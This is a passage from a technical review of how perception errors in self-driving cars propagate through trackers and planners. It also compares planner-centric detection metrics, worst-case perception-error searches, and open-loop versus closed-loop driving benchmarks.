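*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this second step. The procedure holds a scene fixed, inserts a hypothetical object at one position after another, and checks whether the planner's action changes. A missed object would matter at any position where the action changes. The procedure also looks for a set of detections that is enough to keep the current action. A phantom or misplaced box can matter if it belongs to that set.

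Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) with a simple braking controller that responds only to objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and is set to stop the car 2 metres short of the nearest one. The car brakes when stopping there requires a deceleration of at least 3.4 metres per second squared, and brakes hard when it requires at least 6.0. The stopping distance, v²/2a, is 36 metres at 3.4 and 20 metres at 6.0. With the 2-metre gap, the car brakes for an object in the corridor from 38 metres away and brakes hard from 22.

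Missing a pedestrian changes the car's action at 30 metres but not yet at 60 metres. If the car is already braking for a lorry at 30 metres, only missing an object within 22 metres would change its action. If it is already braking hard, detecting a missed object would not have made it brake harder, and the error to look for is a false box that caused the braking.

Testing objects one at a time can miss the cause of the braking. If two stationary cars side by side each justify hard braking, removing either one leaves the action unchanged, so the engineer also has to remove them together. Some planners add up the contributions of many objects, so several objects that would not change the plan individually could change it together.

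Most of the image doesn't affect what a controller like this does. Pham Cong and colleagues ran a high-resolution detector only on the regions that their probing picked out. This used about a quarter of the pixels and led to the same action as running the detector on the whole image in about 98% of frames. The 98% measures agreement with the high-resolution detector rather than correct driving, since that detector can itself be wrong.

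Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often a change in detection reaches the brakes. They ran one detector on small and large versions of 3,376 nuScenes frames and passed both sets of detections to a braking controller. A loss penalised braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing command. Using the larger image changed this loss on 273 frames and made it worse on 40% of those. In one frame, the detector found a bus in the larger image that it had missed in the smaller one. The bus was outside the car's path, but its estimated position was inside, so the controller braked hard.

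The answer also depends on the planner, so changing the planner means repeating the analysis. Across 1,440 recorded driving situations, the larger image changed the safety loss in 45 cases with PDM-Closed, a published planner, but in only 5 with IDM, a simple car-following model.

These tests score one decision at a time. When Pham Cong and Ho let PDM-Closed drive on for eight seconds in simulation, the single-decision result predicted the direction of the final change in 57% of 70 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance (confidence interval 40% to 73%). Probing can narrow down which errors are worth testing, but those errors still need a closed-loop test, in which the car keeps driving after the error.

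### How a tracker creates and deletes objects

Few planners act directly on single frames, because a tracker usually comes first. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a noisy measurement. For each object, the filter stores a state x, such as position and speed, and moves it forward at every frame. *Online Multi-Target Tracking for Maneuvering Vehicles in Dynamic Road Context* (2019) gives the usual motion equation:

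x_t = F x_{t−1} + w

F applies the expected motion, for example by adding speed times elapsed time to the position. The random term w stands for everything that the motion model leaves out, such as a driver braking. The tracker then matches its predictions to the new detections, often by distance or overlap. Where it finds a match, the filter moves the predicted position part of the way towards the detected one:

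new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

For a position that the detector measures directly, the gain K lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the detector is more reliable relative to the motion model. If the filter predicts a lorry at 40 metres, the detector measures 42 metres and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 40.6 metres. If no detection matches, the filter keeps its prediction and increases the uncertainty of that estimate.

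Two settings, H and R, control when an object enters and leaves the planner's list. The tracker creates a track after H consecutive frames with a detection and deletes it after R consecutive frames without one (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*). The table converts three published settings into time and distance for a car travelling at 35 mph, at 20 frames a second.

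| Tracker | H, R | Time and distance to create | Time and distance to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4, 6 | 0.2 s, 3.1 m | 0.3 s, 4.7 m |
| Autoware.AI | 3, 5 | 0.15 s, 2.3 m | 0.25 s, 3.9 m |
| Research tracker | 4, 40 | 0.2 s, 3.1 m | 2 s, 31 m |

The same counts cover different lengths of time at different frame rates. *DORT* (2023), a camera-only tracker, deletes a track after more than two consecutive misses. Three misses last 0.15 seconds at 20 frames a second but 1.5 seconds at two frames a second.

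Other trackers use the detector's confidence as well as the count. The baseline in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper on Waymo's public dataset, gives each track a score between 0 and 3. A detection adds its confidence to the score and a miss subtracts 0.3, so an established track with a score of 3 reaches zero after ten misses, while a new track with one detection at 0.6 confidence reaches zero after two. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes SimpleTrack, which maintains an existing track with detections too weak to start a new one. Both methods help keep established objects on the list when detections are weak or missing, without making it equally easy for a phantom to enter.

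### Missed frames and braking distance

With H = 4, a car at 35 mph travels 3 metres while the tracker confirms a new object. The car then needs 20 metres to stop with hard braking, or 36 metres with gentler braking. The detector therefore has to first detect the object at least 23 metres away for hard braking, or 39 metres for gentler braking, and detect it in four consecutive frames. Computing time and brake delay add to both distances.

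Frequent misses add much more to this distance than occasional ones. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, getting four detections in a row takes about 5 frames on average. At a 60% miss rate it takes about 63 frames, or 3.2 seconds, during which the car travels 50 metres. So if a detector finds a pedestrian in only 40% of frames, the pedestrian may not be on the list before the car has to brake.

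An existing track is much harder to lose. At the same 60% miss rate, the chance that six given frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, but the chance of six misses in a row somewhere in a second of driving is about 29%. With R = 40, the chance that forty given frames are all misses is about one in 750 million.

Gentle braking leaves less room for late detection. Wang and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 35 mph, after manipulating the sign with a previously published method. The car always stopped in time when it braked at 6.0 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4, it overran the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. A stronger manipulation, which they designed to account for braking distance, made the car overrun in at least 90% of runs at either braking rate.

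### Why misses come in runs

The probabilities above hold only if detection in each frame is independent of the others. Wang and colleagues also assumed this in their simulations, dropping detections at random according to the detection rate measured at each distance. But successive frames are only a twentieth of a second apart and show almost the same scene. If glare, a dark coat or a parked van hides a pedestrian from the detector in one frame, the cause is usually still there in the next.

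Suppose the average miss rate stays at 60%, but a miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. To keep it there, a detection must have an 85% chance of being followed by another detection. Runs of misses then average 10 frames, compared with 2.5 if misses are independent. The chance of missing six given consecutive frames rises from 4.7% to 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or 35%. For forty, it rises from one in 750 million to about 1%.

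Runs can help the tracker pick up a new object, because detections now come in runs too. After a miss, the tracker needs about 20 frames on average to get four detections in a row, compared with 63 under independence. Estimates that assume independence can therefore overstate both how reliably the tracker keeps a track and how long it takes to create one.

The 90% is only an example. To get the real figure, an engineer has to measure run lengths in recordings from the detector, separately for conditions such as night and rain. The same measurements are needed for perception error models, which replace the camera and detector in a simulation with a statistical model of their mistakes. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes using these models to estimate how often automatic emergency braking fails. That estimate could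 be badly wrong if the model has the right miss rate but the wrong run lengths.

### Five errors followed through the stack

If the detector misses a cyclist for five frames and the cyclist already has a track, Apollo's setting keeps the track, and the Kalman filter moves it forward at its last known speed. The tracker in *Multi-object Detection, Tracking and Prediction in Rugged Dynamic Environments* (2023) also uses the predicted position, until it deletes the track after five misses. This works well if the cyclist rides straight on. If the cyclist turns during the gap, the next detection may be too far from the prediction to match, and the tracker has to start a new track. In *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), a widely copied baseline, new tracks start with zero velocity, so a moving cyclist is briefly listed as stationary. A child stepping out from between parked vans has no track yet,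 and each missed frame leaves 0.8 metres less for braking. If the car has lidar, the lidar points may still trigger an emergency stop.

The same settings have the opposite effect on a phantom object. Requiring four consecutive detections removes a false car that appears for one or two frames. If the phantom lasts four frames, it gets a track, and a high R keeps it in the list after the detector stops reporting it. With R = 40, it stays for another 2 seconds. Braking at 3.4 metres per second squared for that long slows the car from 35 to 20 mph, with traffic behind it. The planner ignores the phantom if it lies well outside the car's path.

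Many false detections probably last longer than a few frames. When Pham Cong and Ho required detections to persist for three frames, the share of changes that made a decision worse moved by at most 6.8 percentage points. If most false detections had been momentary, this filter should have made a larger difference. Requiring more frames would remove more false detections, but it would also delay the response to every real object.

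A flickering class does little harm if the tracker matches detections by position and takes the most frequent class over several frames, but it does more if the tracker matches only detections of the same class. If the detector's output alternates between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", neither class gets the four detections in a row needed to start a track when H = 4, so an object detected in every frame never gets a track. Other trackers keep the object but discard its history when the class changes, which leaves the prediction stage with no past motion to work from. This happened before the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

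The Kalman filter smooths out a 2-metre depth error if the error varies from frame to frame. With K = 0.3, a single detection 2 metres too far away moves the estimate by 0.6 metres, and later correct detections bring it back. If every detection is 2 metres too far, the estimate is off by 1.3 metres after three frames and by almost the full 2 metres after ten, because the filter treats errors as random noise and cannot remove a constant one.

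If a controller aims to stop 2 metres behind a lorry, a constant 2-metre overestimate of the distance leaves no gap. Depth estimates often improve as the lorry grows larger in the image, which gives the controller time to correct its braking. The same error can also shift an object's estimated position sideways by a few tenths of a metre, enough to place a parked car at the edge of the corridor in the autonomous car's path. A sudden error can look like motion and corrupt the estimated speed.

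A wrong heading is easiest to correct for a moving object, because the tracker can compare the box's heading with the direction the object has been moving. If the prediction stage relies on the box's heading instead, the error in the predicted position grows with time. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 3 seconds, so a heading error of 20 degrees puts the predicted position about 5 metres to one side, possibly in another lane. Such errors are common. BEVDet's average heading error with a ResNet-50 was about 34 degrees.

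The tracker can't use motion to check the heading of a parked vehicle. If the box around a van 5 metres long and 2 metres wide is rotated by 20 degrees, it takes up 3.6 metres across the road instead of 2. The planner may then stop for a van it could have passed. If the prediction stage uses headings to assign vehicles to lanes, a box facing backwards can also put the van in the wrong lane.

### What end-to-end planners pass on

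An end-to-end planner may have no boxes or tracks for an engineer to alter. Learning by Cheating trains a driving network by imitation. A ResNet-34 processes the image from a front camera, and the network combines the ResNet's features with the car's speed. The network has four branches, for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane, and one of them outputs five waypoints on the road ahead. A conventional controller fits a curve to the waypoints and works out the steering, throttle and brakes. The network has no tracker, so it has nothing like H to filter out an error that lasts one frame.

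TransFuser adds lidar. Its first version used one ResNet for camera images and another for an overhead grid of lidar points, and the two exchanged information through attention at several stages. It then condensed both sets of features into one list of numbers, which a small network used to produce the waypoints.

UniAD uses a ResNet-101 to build an overhead grid and keeps separate stages for tracking, mapping, predicting motion, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that these stages exchange queries, each representing something such as a vehicle or a lane. A query can preserve uncertainty about whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian, which a box with one class label loses. VAD, whose standard version uses a ResNet-50, describes lanes and road users as sets of points and lines, which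 takes less computation than UniAD's dense grids.

*HiP-AD* (2025), a later planner, updates recognition and planning together several times instead of finishing recognition first, so an early plan can influence which image features the network uses next. If a jointly trained planner keeps explicit outputs, an engineer can still inspect or alter them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists lanes, occupied areas and uncertainty estimates among the possible outputs.

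### Whether joint training reduces error propagation

In a jointly trained planner, gradients from the error in the final path also adjust the recognition stages. Recognition can therefore improve on the objects that matter most to the plan, and later stages can adapt to the mistakes that earlier ones usually make. Both are good reasons to expect fewer errors to reach the plan, but the experimental evidence is mixed.

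The clearest evidence in favour comes from *HiP-AD*. On a small set of routes from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, its combined version clearly outperformed a version that ran recognition first and planning second. Recognition still matters after joint training. *Visual Point Cloud Forecasting enables Scalable Autonomous Driving* (2023) gave UniAD better pre-training, which improved its detection, tracking, prediction and planning at the same time. Worse recognition features can therefore presumably still damage the plan.

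Other experiments cast doubt on whether UniAD needs its chain of stages. Its successor PARA-Drive separated the modules and kept strong open-loop results, according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), which also notes that nobody had tested the design in closed loop. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) removed the usual recognition modules. Its planner had a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and scored much higher than VAD in closed-loop simulation. *Divide and Merge* (2025) kept the modules but separated learning how objects move from learning what they are. These designs differ from UniAD in several ways, so comparing them with it does not show how much joint training itself helps.

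Useful information can also get lost after recognition. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a new way of choosing speed in UniAD. With UniAD's original planning head, the driving score, which rewards completing the route and penalises violations, fell from 45.1 to 40.5. With a new head and the same training objective, it rose to 59.4. The paper's explanation is that the original head compresses all the scene information into a single query, while the new one has separate queries for the different criteria for judging speed. Better recognition may not help if the planning head discards the result.

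Pham Cong and Ho found that better input had the same mixed effect on an end-to-end camera planner as on modular systems. Switching from images of half the width and height to full-size images changed the planner's score on some frames, and 42% of those changes were for the worse.

### Adding noise and faults inside the network

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied which connections inside UniAD matter most. During training, they added small amounts of noise, computed to increase the network's total error, at five points: the camera images and the connections from tracking to motion prediction, from mapping to motion prediction, from motion prediction to occupancy, and from motion prediction to planning. They then attacked the trained network and measured the average distance between its planned path and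 the recorded one.

Before training with noise, one standard attack on the images raised UniAD's path error from 1.08 to 2.43 metres and VAD's from 0.73 to 0.93. Training with noise at all five points reduced UniAD's error under attack to 1.72 metres but raised its error on clean images to 1.28.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training 20 times for each combination of noise. When they used only one kind, noise between tracking and motion prediction helped most, and leaving it out of the full set did the most damage. They concluded that this connection is important and fragile, which fits the modular case, where the predicted path depends on a track's position, speed and history. A separate comparison of noise levels makes the ranking less certain, because the error under attack was higher without image noise (2.17 metres) or without noise between motion prediction and planning (2.13 metres)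 than without noise between tracking and motion prediction (2.11 metres). These tests measure how well training protects the network against deliberate worst-case changes, so an ordinary missed cyclist could have a different effect.

Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues damaged Learning by Cheating more directly in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*. They flipped two bits in one of its weights, as a memory fault might, and had the network drive along a curved road in simulation. The car left its lane dangerously in 5.9% of runs when the weight was chosen at random, and in 14% when it was one of the 50 they ranked as most important. Each of these departures ended in a crash. Yang, Smirni and colleagues also report swerving and driving through red lights after such faults, with more trouble in rain, in *Reliable Operation of Machine Learning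 Models in Autonomous Driving Systems*.

In one run, four of the five waypoints were correct and one was clearly wrong. The controller fitted its curve to all five, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall. Checking each waypoint against the others might have caught the error before it reached the steering.

Schmedding and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that returns control to the driver when its checks find a problem. Faults in its 50 most important weights caused dangerous lane departures in 16.3% of runs and unsafe following distances in 7.9%, but crashes in no more than 0.5%. OpenPilot uses a different network and relies on a human driver, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the checks. The results do show that a network error need not cause a crash when the checks or the driver can intervene.

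Errors can also build up over time in closed-loop driving. A slightly wrong plan moves the car, which changes the next camera image and may make the next plan worse. *UniTeD* (2026) presents a more recent planner that generates its output by repeatedly removing noise, and claims that this corrects earlier errors at each step. The paper illustrates the claim with example drives, which cannot establish how often the correction works.

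Open-loop measures miss this build-up, and they can also give conflicting results for a single plan. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adjusted UniAD as it processed images with simulated snow. One second ahead, the path error fell from 0.44 to 0.42 metres, but the collision rate rose from 0.38% to 0.48%. Averaged over all three seconds, both improved.

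## Scoring recognition by its effect on the plan

Two detectors with the same NDS can differ greatly in safety. Suppose a test set contains 100 cars and 100 pedestrians. Detector A misses only a parked car 45 metres away, on the far side of the road. Detector B misses only a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, in the ego vehicle's lane. Each has a recall of 99% in one class and 100% in the other, so their mAP is the same. If their boxes are equally accurate, their NDS is the same too, since it combines mAP with the average errors of the matched boxes. At 35 mph, the simple braking controller from the previous section would drive correctly with detector A, but with detector B it would not brake for the pedestrian when it should brake hard.

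### Comparing the plan with and without the errors

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change a plan. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), takes four steps:

1. Train a planner on recorded driving, using the human-labelled objects as its input.
2. Run it on a test scene with the labelled objects. For each future moment, it gives a probability for every position that the car might occupy.
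3. Run it again with the detector's objects.
4. Measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities and add up the results over the future moments.

As a formula,

PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | o\*) ‖ p(x | o) )

where x is the car's position at one future moment, o\* the labelled objects, o the detected objects, and the sum covers all the future moments. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

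D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

Suppose the planner chooses only between stopping and continuing. With the pedestrian in its input, it gives stopping a probability of 0.9. Without the pedestrian, the probability falls to 0.05. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If missing the parked car only lowers the probability of continuing from 0.95 to 0.94, the divergence is about 0.001.

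Philion and colleagues used a convolutional network as the planner. Its input is an overhead grid of 0.3-metre cells that reaches 60 metres ahead and contains three map layers and the objects from the past two seconds. Its output is a heat map of the car's position at each quarter of a second. They trained it on about 1.2 million recorded paths from nuScenes, including those of other cars. On average, the most likely position on the heat map was 1.27 metres from the true one.

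PKL accounts for context that NDS does not. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL was worse if the vehicles were close or fast, while NDS barely changed. They also placed false objects at one position after another and found that the most harmful positions lay mainly along the car's likely path. Pham Cong and colleagues later did much the same with hypothetical objects.

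"Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics" compares PKL with human judgement in 75 scenes, each with a pair of faulty detections that NDS and PKL ranked in opposite order of danger. Online workers judged which detection in each pair was more dangerous, and 79% of their 730 responses matched PKL's ranking. Some comments suggest that workers misunderstood the task, for example by thinking that the car had crashed. The responses are also opinions about danger, which may differ from what would happen on the road.

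### Planning-critical and planning-invariant error

The size of a change in the plan doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. A car may swerve widely around a phantom traffic cone without hitting anything. But if a detector places a real cone slightly to one side of its true position, the path may barely change and the car may hit the cone. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) therefore examines how the planner compares its options as well as the path it chooses.

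Their method applies to planners that give each possible action a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The preference for action a over action b is

preference = E[U(a)] − E[U(b)]

where E is the average over the possible positions of the objects, according to the detector. An error matters to this choice only if it changes the preference. Li and Yang treat the error as a vector and split it into two parts at right angles. The planning-critical part lies along the difference between the two utility functions and accounts for the entire change in preference. The planning-invariant part has no effect on it.

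In one example, a car 2 metres wide drives along the middle of a 6-metre road. A cone stands somewhere between 2 and 3 metres left of centre, but the detector places it between 0 and 1 metre left. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5 and passing safely 0. Continuing beats braking by 5 with the cone's true position, but braking beats continuing by 5 with the detected one, so the error changes the preference by 10. The planning-critical part of the error makes up a third of its squared size.

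Now suppose the detector places the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the right. The position error grows from 2 metres to 5, but the car can still pass, so the preference stays the same and the whole error is planning-invariant.

Li and Yang score a detector by comparing the best action under the true objects with every other action the planner considered, and taking the largest loss of preference. In their test, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needed about 30 metres to stop. Missing an obstacle at 30 metres scored worse than missing one at 20 or 25 metres, because the car could not have avoided the nearer ones anyway. Under PKL, the miss at 20 metres scored worst. Braking for an obstacle at 20 metres would still reduce the speed of the impact, so the ranking depends on how much weight the utility function gives to a slower crash.

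Li and Yang also asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of real scenarios in which the scores disagreed. The drivers sided with the new score over NDS in 82% of comparisons and over PKL in 61%. In another test, a lidar detector was trained for 15 passes through the data. Its NDS tended to rise until the end, but its PKL and new score improved little after the seventh pass. An engineer who chose the version with the highest NDS might therefore not choose the one that is best for driving.

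### Imitating a detector's mistakes

Both scores measure errors in recorded scenes, but a perception error model can generate new errors. It takes the true objects in a scene and produces a list like the one a particular detector would have produced, with similar misses, phantom objects and misplaced boxes. Engineers train it by running the detector on labelled recordings and having the model learn how the detector's output differs from the labels.

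A simple error model drops objects at the detector's average miss rate and adds random noise to the remaining boxes. It treats each object separately, so it cannot reproduce mistakes that involve several boxes, such as two detections of one car at different depths. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed model built with a transformer, which processes all the objects and the map together. Each object also has a set of adjustable numbers that select among the error patterns the model has learned.

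Hanselmann and colleagues imitated three camera detectors, DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR, all with a ResNet-101 backbone. They passed the imitated detections to a small planner trained to copy human driving on nuScenes. A search then adjusted the numbers to bring the planned path closer to another object, keeping each one within three standard deviations of its usual value. The table gives the share of scenes in which the three-second plan ran into something.

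| Detector | With the detector's real output | With the model's most likely output | With the worst errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% |

The values in the first two columns are close, so the model is a reasonable stand-in for the detectors in this test. For BEVFormer, the worst errors raised the collision rate 85% above the rate for the model's most likely output. These errors were no larger than those DETR3D makes on the same recordings, but they often made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly in stationary traffic.

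Hanselmann and colleagues compared each plan with recorded traffic, so the other drivers could not react and the car could not correct its plan a moment later. There was also no tracker to smooth the boxes before they reached the planner. A complete driving system might therefore avoid some of these collisions.

### Searching for nearly perfect recognition that causes a crash

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) included a tracker, a Kalman filter that deletes a car after one second without a detection. They tested two planners in the CARLA simulator, one that optimises its path and one that follows a lane using IDM, the car-following model. They used an error model based on BEVFusion, a camera and lidar detector, to tune the system until 100 random error samples in each scenario caused no collisions.

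They then searched for errors that would cause a collision while keeping the detection score as high as possible. First, they hid each vehicle for a whole run to find which ones mattered. Next, they shortened the gap in detection as far as they could with the car still crashing. Finally, they restored detections at random and added small position and heading errors, keeping a change only if it raised the score and the car still crashed.

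| Scenario | Planner | Missed detections | Correct detections | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | IDM | 148 | 327 | 0.81 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes another | IDM | 67 | 615 | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | Optimising | 22 | 706 | 0.96 |
| Right turn | Optimising | 27 | 600 | 0.97 |
| Left turn across traffic | Optimising | 1 | 389 | 0.98 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection and an average position error of 6 centimetres were enough. The tracker would normally bridge one missed frame, so the timing and direction of the small position errors must also have mattered. In some runs, the search had shifted several successive positions in a way that made the tracker's estimates wrong.

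Most of these error sequences had a higher NDS than 99% of the real BEVFusion results used for comparison, so a high detection score cannot rule out a crash. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the sequences, most of the collisions soon disappeared while NDS stayed high. This suggests that error combinations that cause crashes are rare, but they could not estimate the probability. None of the 100 random samples led to a crash, but if the samples were independent, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3%.

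### How far to trust a score based on a planner

A detector's PKL can change when the planner changes, even if the detections stay the same. A weak planner can also hide bad recognition. If the planner ignores every object and drives straight ahead, its plan never changes, so even a detector that finds nothing gets a perfect PKL of zero. Li and Yang therefore advise testing the planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores computed with the same planner.

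Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such scores predict driving performance. They trained eight lidar detectors, kept two versions of each, and ran all 16 with the same planner on 36 routes in CARLA. The table gives the strength of the correlation between the detectors' scores and their driving results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

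| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's last point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

NDS predicted driving better than either planner-based score, even though those scores used the same planner that drove the car. Average precision weighted toward nearby objects correlated most strongly with collisions, at 0.955. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or the utility-based score. Simply measuring the change in path counts harmless and dangerous changes alike, a weakness Li and Yang describe.

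The result also doesn't address the problem in the example of the parked car and the pedestrian. The 16 detectors probably varied widely in quality, because one version of each came from halfway through training. NDS can rank such a group well and still fail to distinguish between two detectors with nearly equal scores.

Some newer scores account for safety without running a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and treats a box as unsafe if its nearest surface is too far beyond the object's real one, since the car would then have less room than the box indicates. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies simple geometric rules to the boxes and checks the score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. These scores do not depend on one planner, but they cannot reflect how a particular car would respond.

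### Planning without the cameras

End-to-end planners often have no object list to score, so researchers usually compare the planned path with the path the human driver took. This is an open-loop test, because the plan never moves the car. On nuScenes, a planner can score well on this test while hardly using its cameras.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network on 21 numbers giving the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. They call the network an impractical toy, but its average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 samples.

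The recent path came from a human driver, which might have given the network an unfair advantage. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison without the recent path and also counted how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road. "Motion data" in the table means the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning.

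| Planner | Average path error (m) | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Motion data and command, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with motion data | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with motion data | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, with motion data but blank images | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, without motion data | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |

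Blank images reduced VAD's detection score from 0.455 to zero but added only 9 centimetres to its path error. Halving the speed in its input raised the error to 3.19 metres. But the collision rate rose by more than half without the cameras, so they did have some effect. The path errors are low partly because about 74% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right.

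Road-edge crossings separated the planners better, but planners can improve one measure at the expense of another. UniAD's optional final step, which moves the path away from other objects, reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. Collision rates also depend on how the evaluator draws the objects. Zhai and colleagues found that, on a grid of half-metre squares, about 2% of the human drivers' paths counted as collisions, although none of those drivers had hit anything.

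If an altered image barely changes an open-loop plan, the recogniser may be robust, or the planner may not be using the image. To find out which, Li and colleagues blanked the images and altered the motion data in separate tests. Engineers can do the same before relying on a robustness result.

### Letting the plan move the car

Closed-loop tests let the car act on the plan, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives several reasons why their results can differ from those of open-loop tests, which compare the plan with a recorded human drive. A recording contains only situations the human driver got into, so it cannot test whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. A safe plan may also score poorly because the human chose another, and recorded traffic does not respond to the plan. Closed-loop results, however, also depend on the controller and the simulator.

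Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark, has 220 short routes with 44 types of scenario. The driving score for each route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Comparing results requires checking which scoring rules they used. For example, the planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 when slow driving reduced the driving score and 73.86 when the benchmark counted it separately.

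NAVSIM is a compromise that uses real recordings. The planner produces one four-second plan, and a simple model of the car follows it while the recorded traffic moves as before. The first version calculates its score as

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so causing a crash can reduce the whole score to zero.

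The second version of NAVSIM adds penalties for driving the wrong way and ignoring traffic lights, and a second stage that tests the planner again on artificial camera views from around the place where its first plan would have ended. This stage can show whether the planner recovers from a small deviation, without requiring a full simulation. The surrounding traffic in this stage also responds to the car's plan, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026). *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared this approach with closed-loop simulation, using 244 recorded starting points and 4,164 artificial views. The new score correlated strongly with the closed-loop results, while average path error had almost no correlation with them.

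*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on both benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the planners in the same order. Across seven planners, open-loop path error had no reliable relationship with the Bench2Drive driving score. UniAD had the lowest path error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score was 0.90.

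Eight planners are a small sample, and they differ in backbone and training. Some also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive, a cautious planner, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but the cause is uncertain because they say they used the version of the rules that counts slow driving separately. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) was less favourable to NAVSIM's type of score, finding that the score predicted driving performance less well in CARLA than in a simpler simulator. The best alternative the paper proposed reached a correlation of 0.69.

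Neither benchmark isolates the recogniser, so a higher score may come from a better ResNet, a better planner or a controller that follows the path more closely. CARLA's images are computer-generated, and a network may make different mistakes on real camera images.

### Which score to use

NDS is a sensible first filter because it is quick to calculate. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate such scores for a detector and three days to test its driving. When detectors have similar NDS values, the choice of a further score should depend on what the engineer wants to know.

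| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Which of many detectors are worth testing further? | NDS and average precision, with separate results for nearby objects |
| Which detection errors change this planner's decisions? | PKL, or planning-critical error if the planner has a utility function |
| Can plausible errors make this planner crash? | A perception error model with a search for the worst case |
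| How often would typical errors cause a crash? | Many random samples from an error model with realistic runs of misses, in closed loop |
| Does an end-to-end planner use its cameras? | Blank the images, then change the motion data separately |
| Does the whole system drive better? | A closed-loop benchmark with responsive traffic, plus a test on real recordings |

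## Finding out what the network relies on

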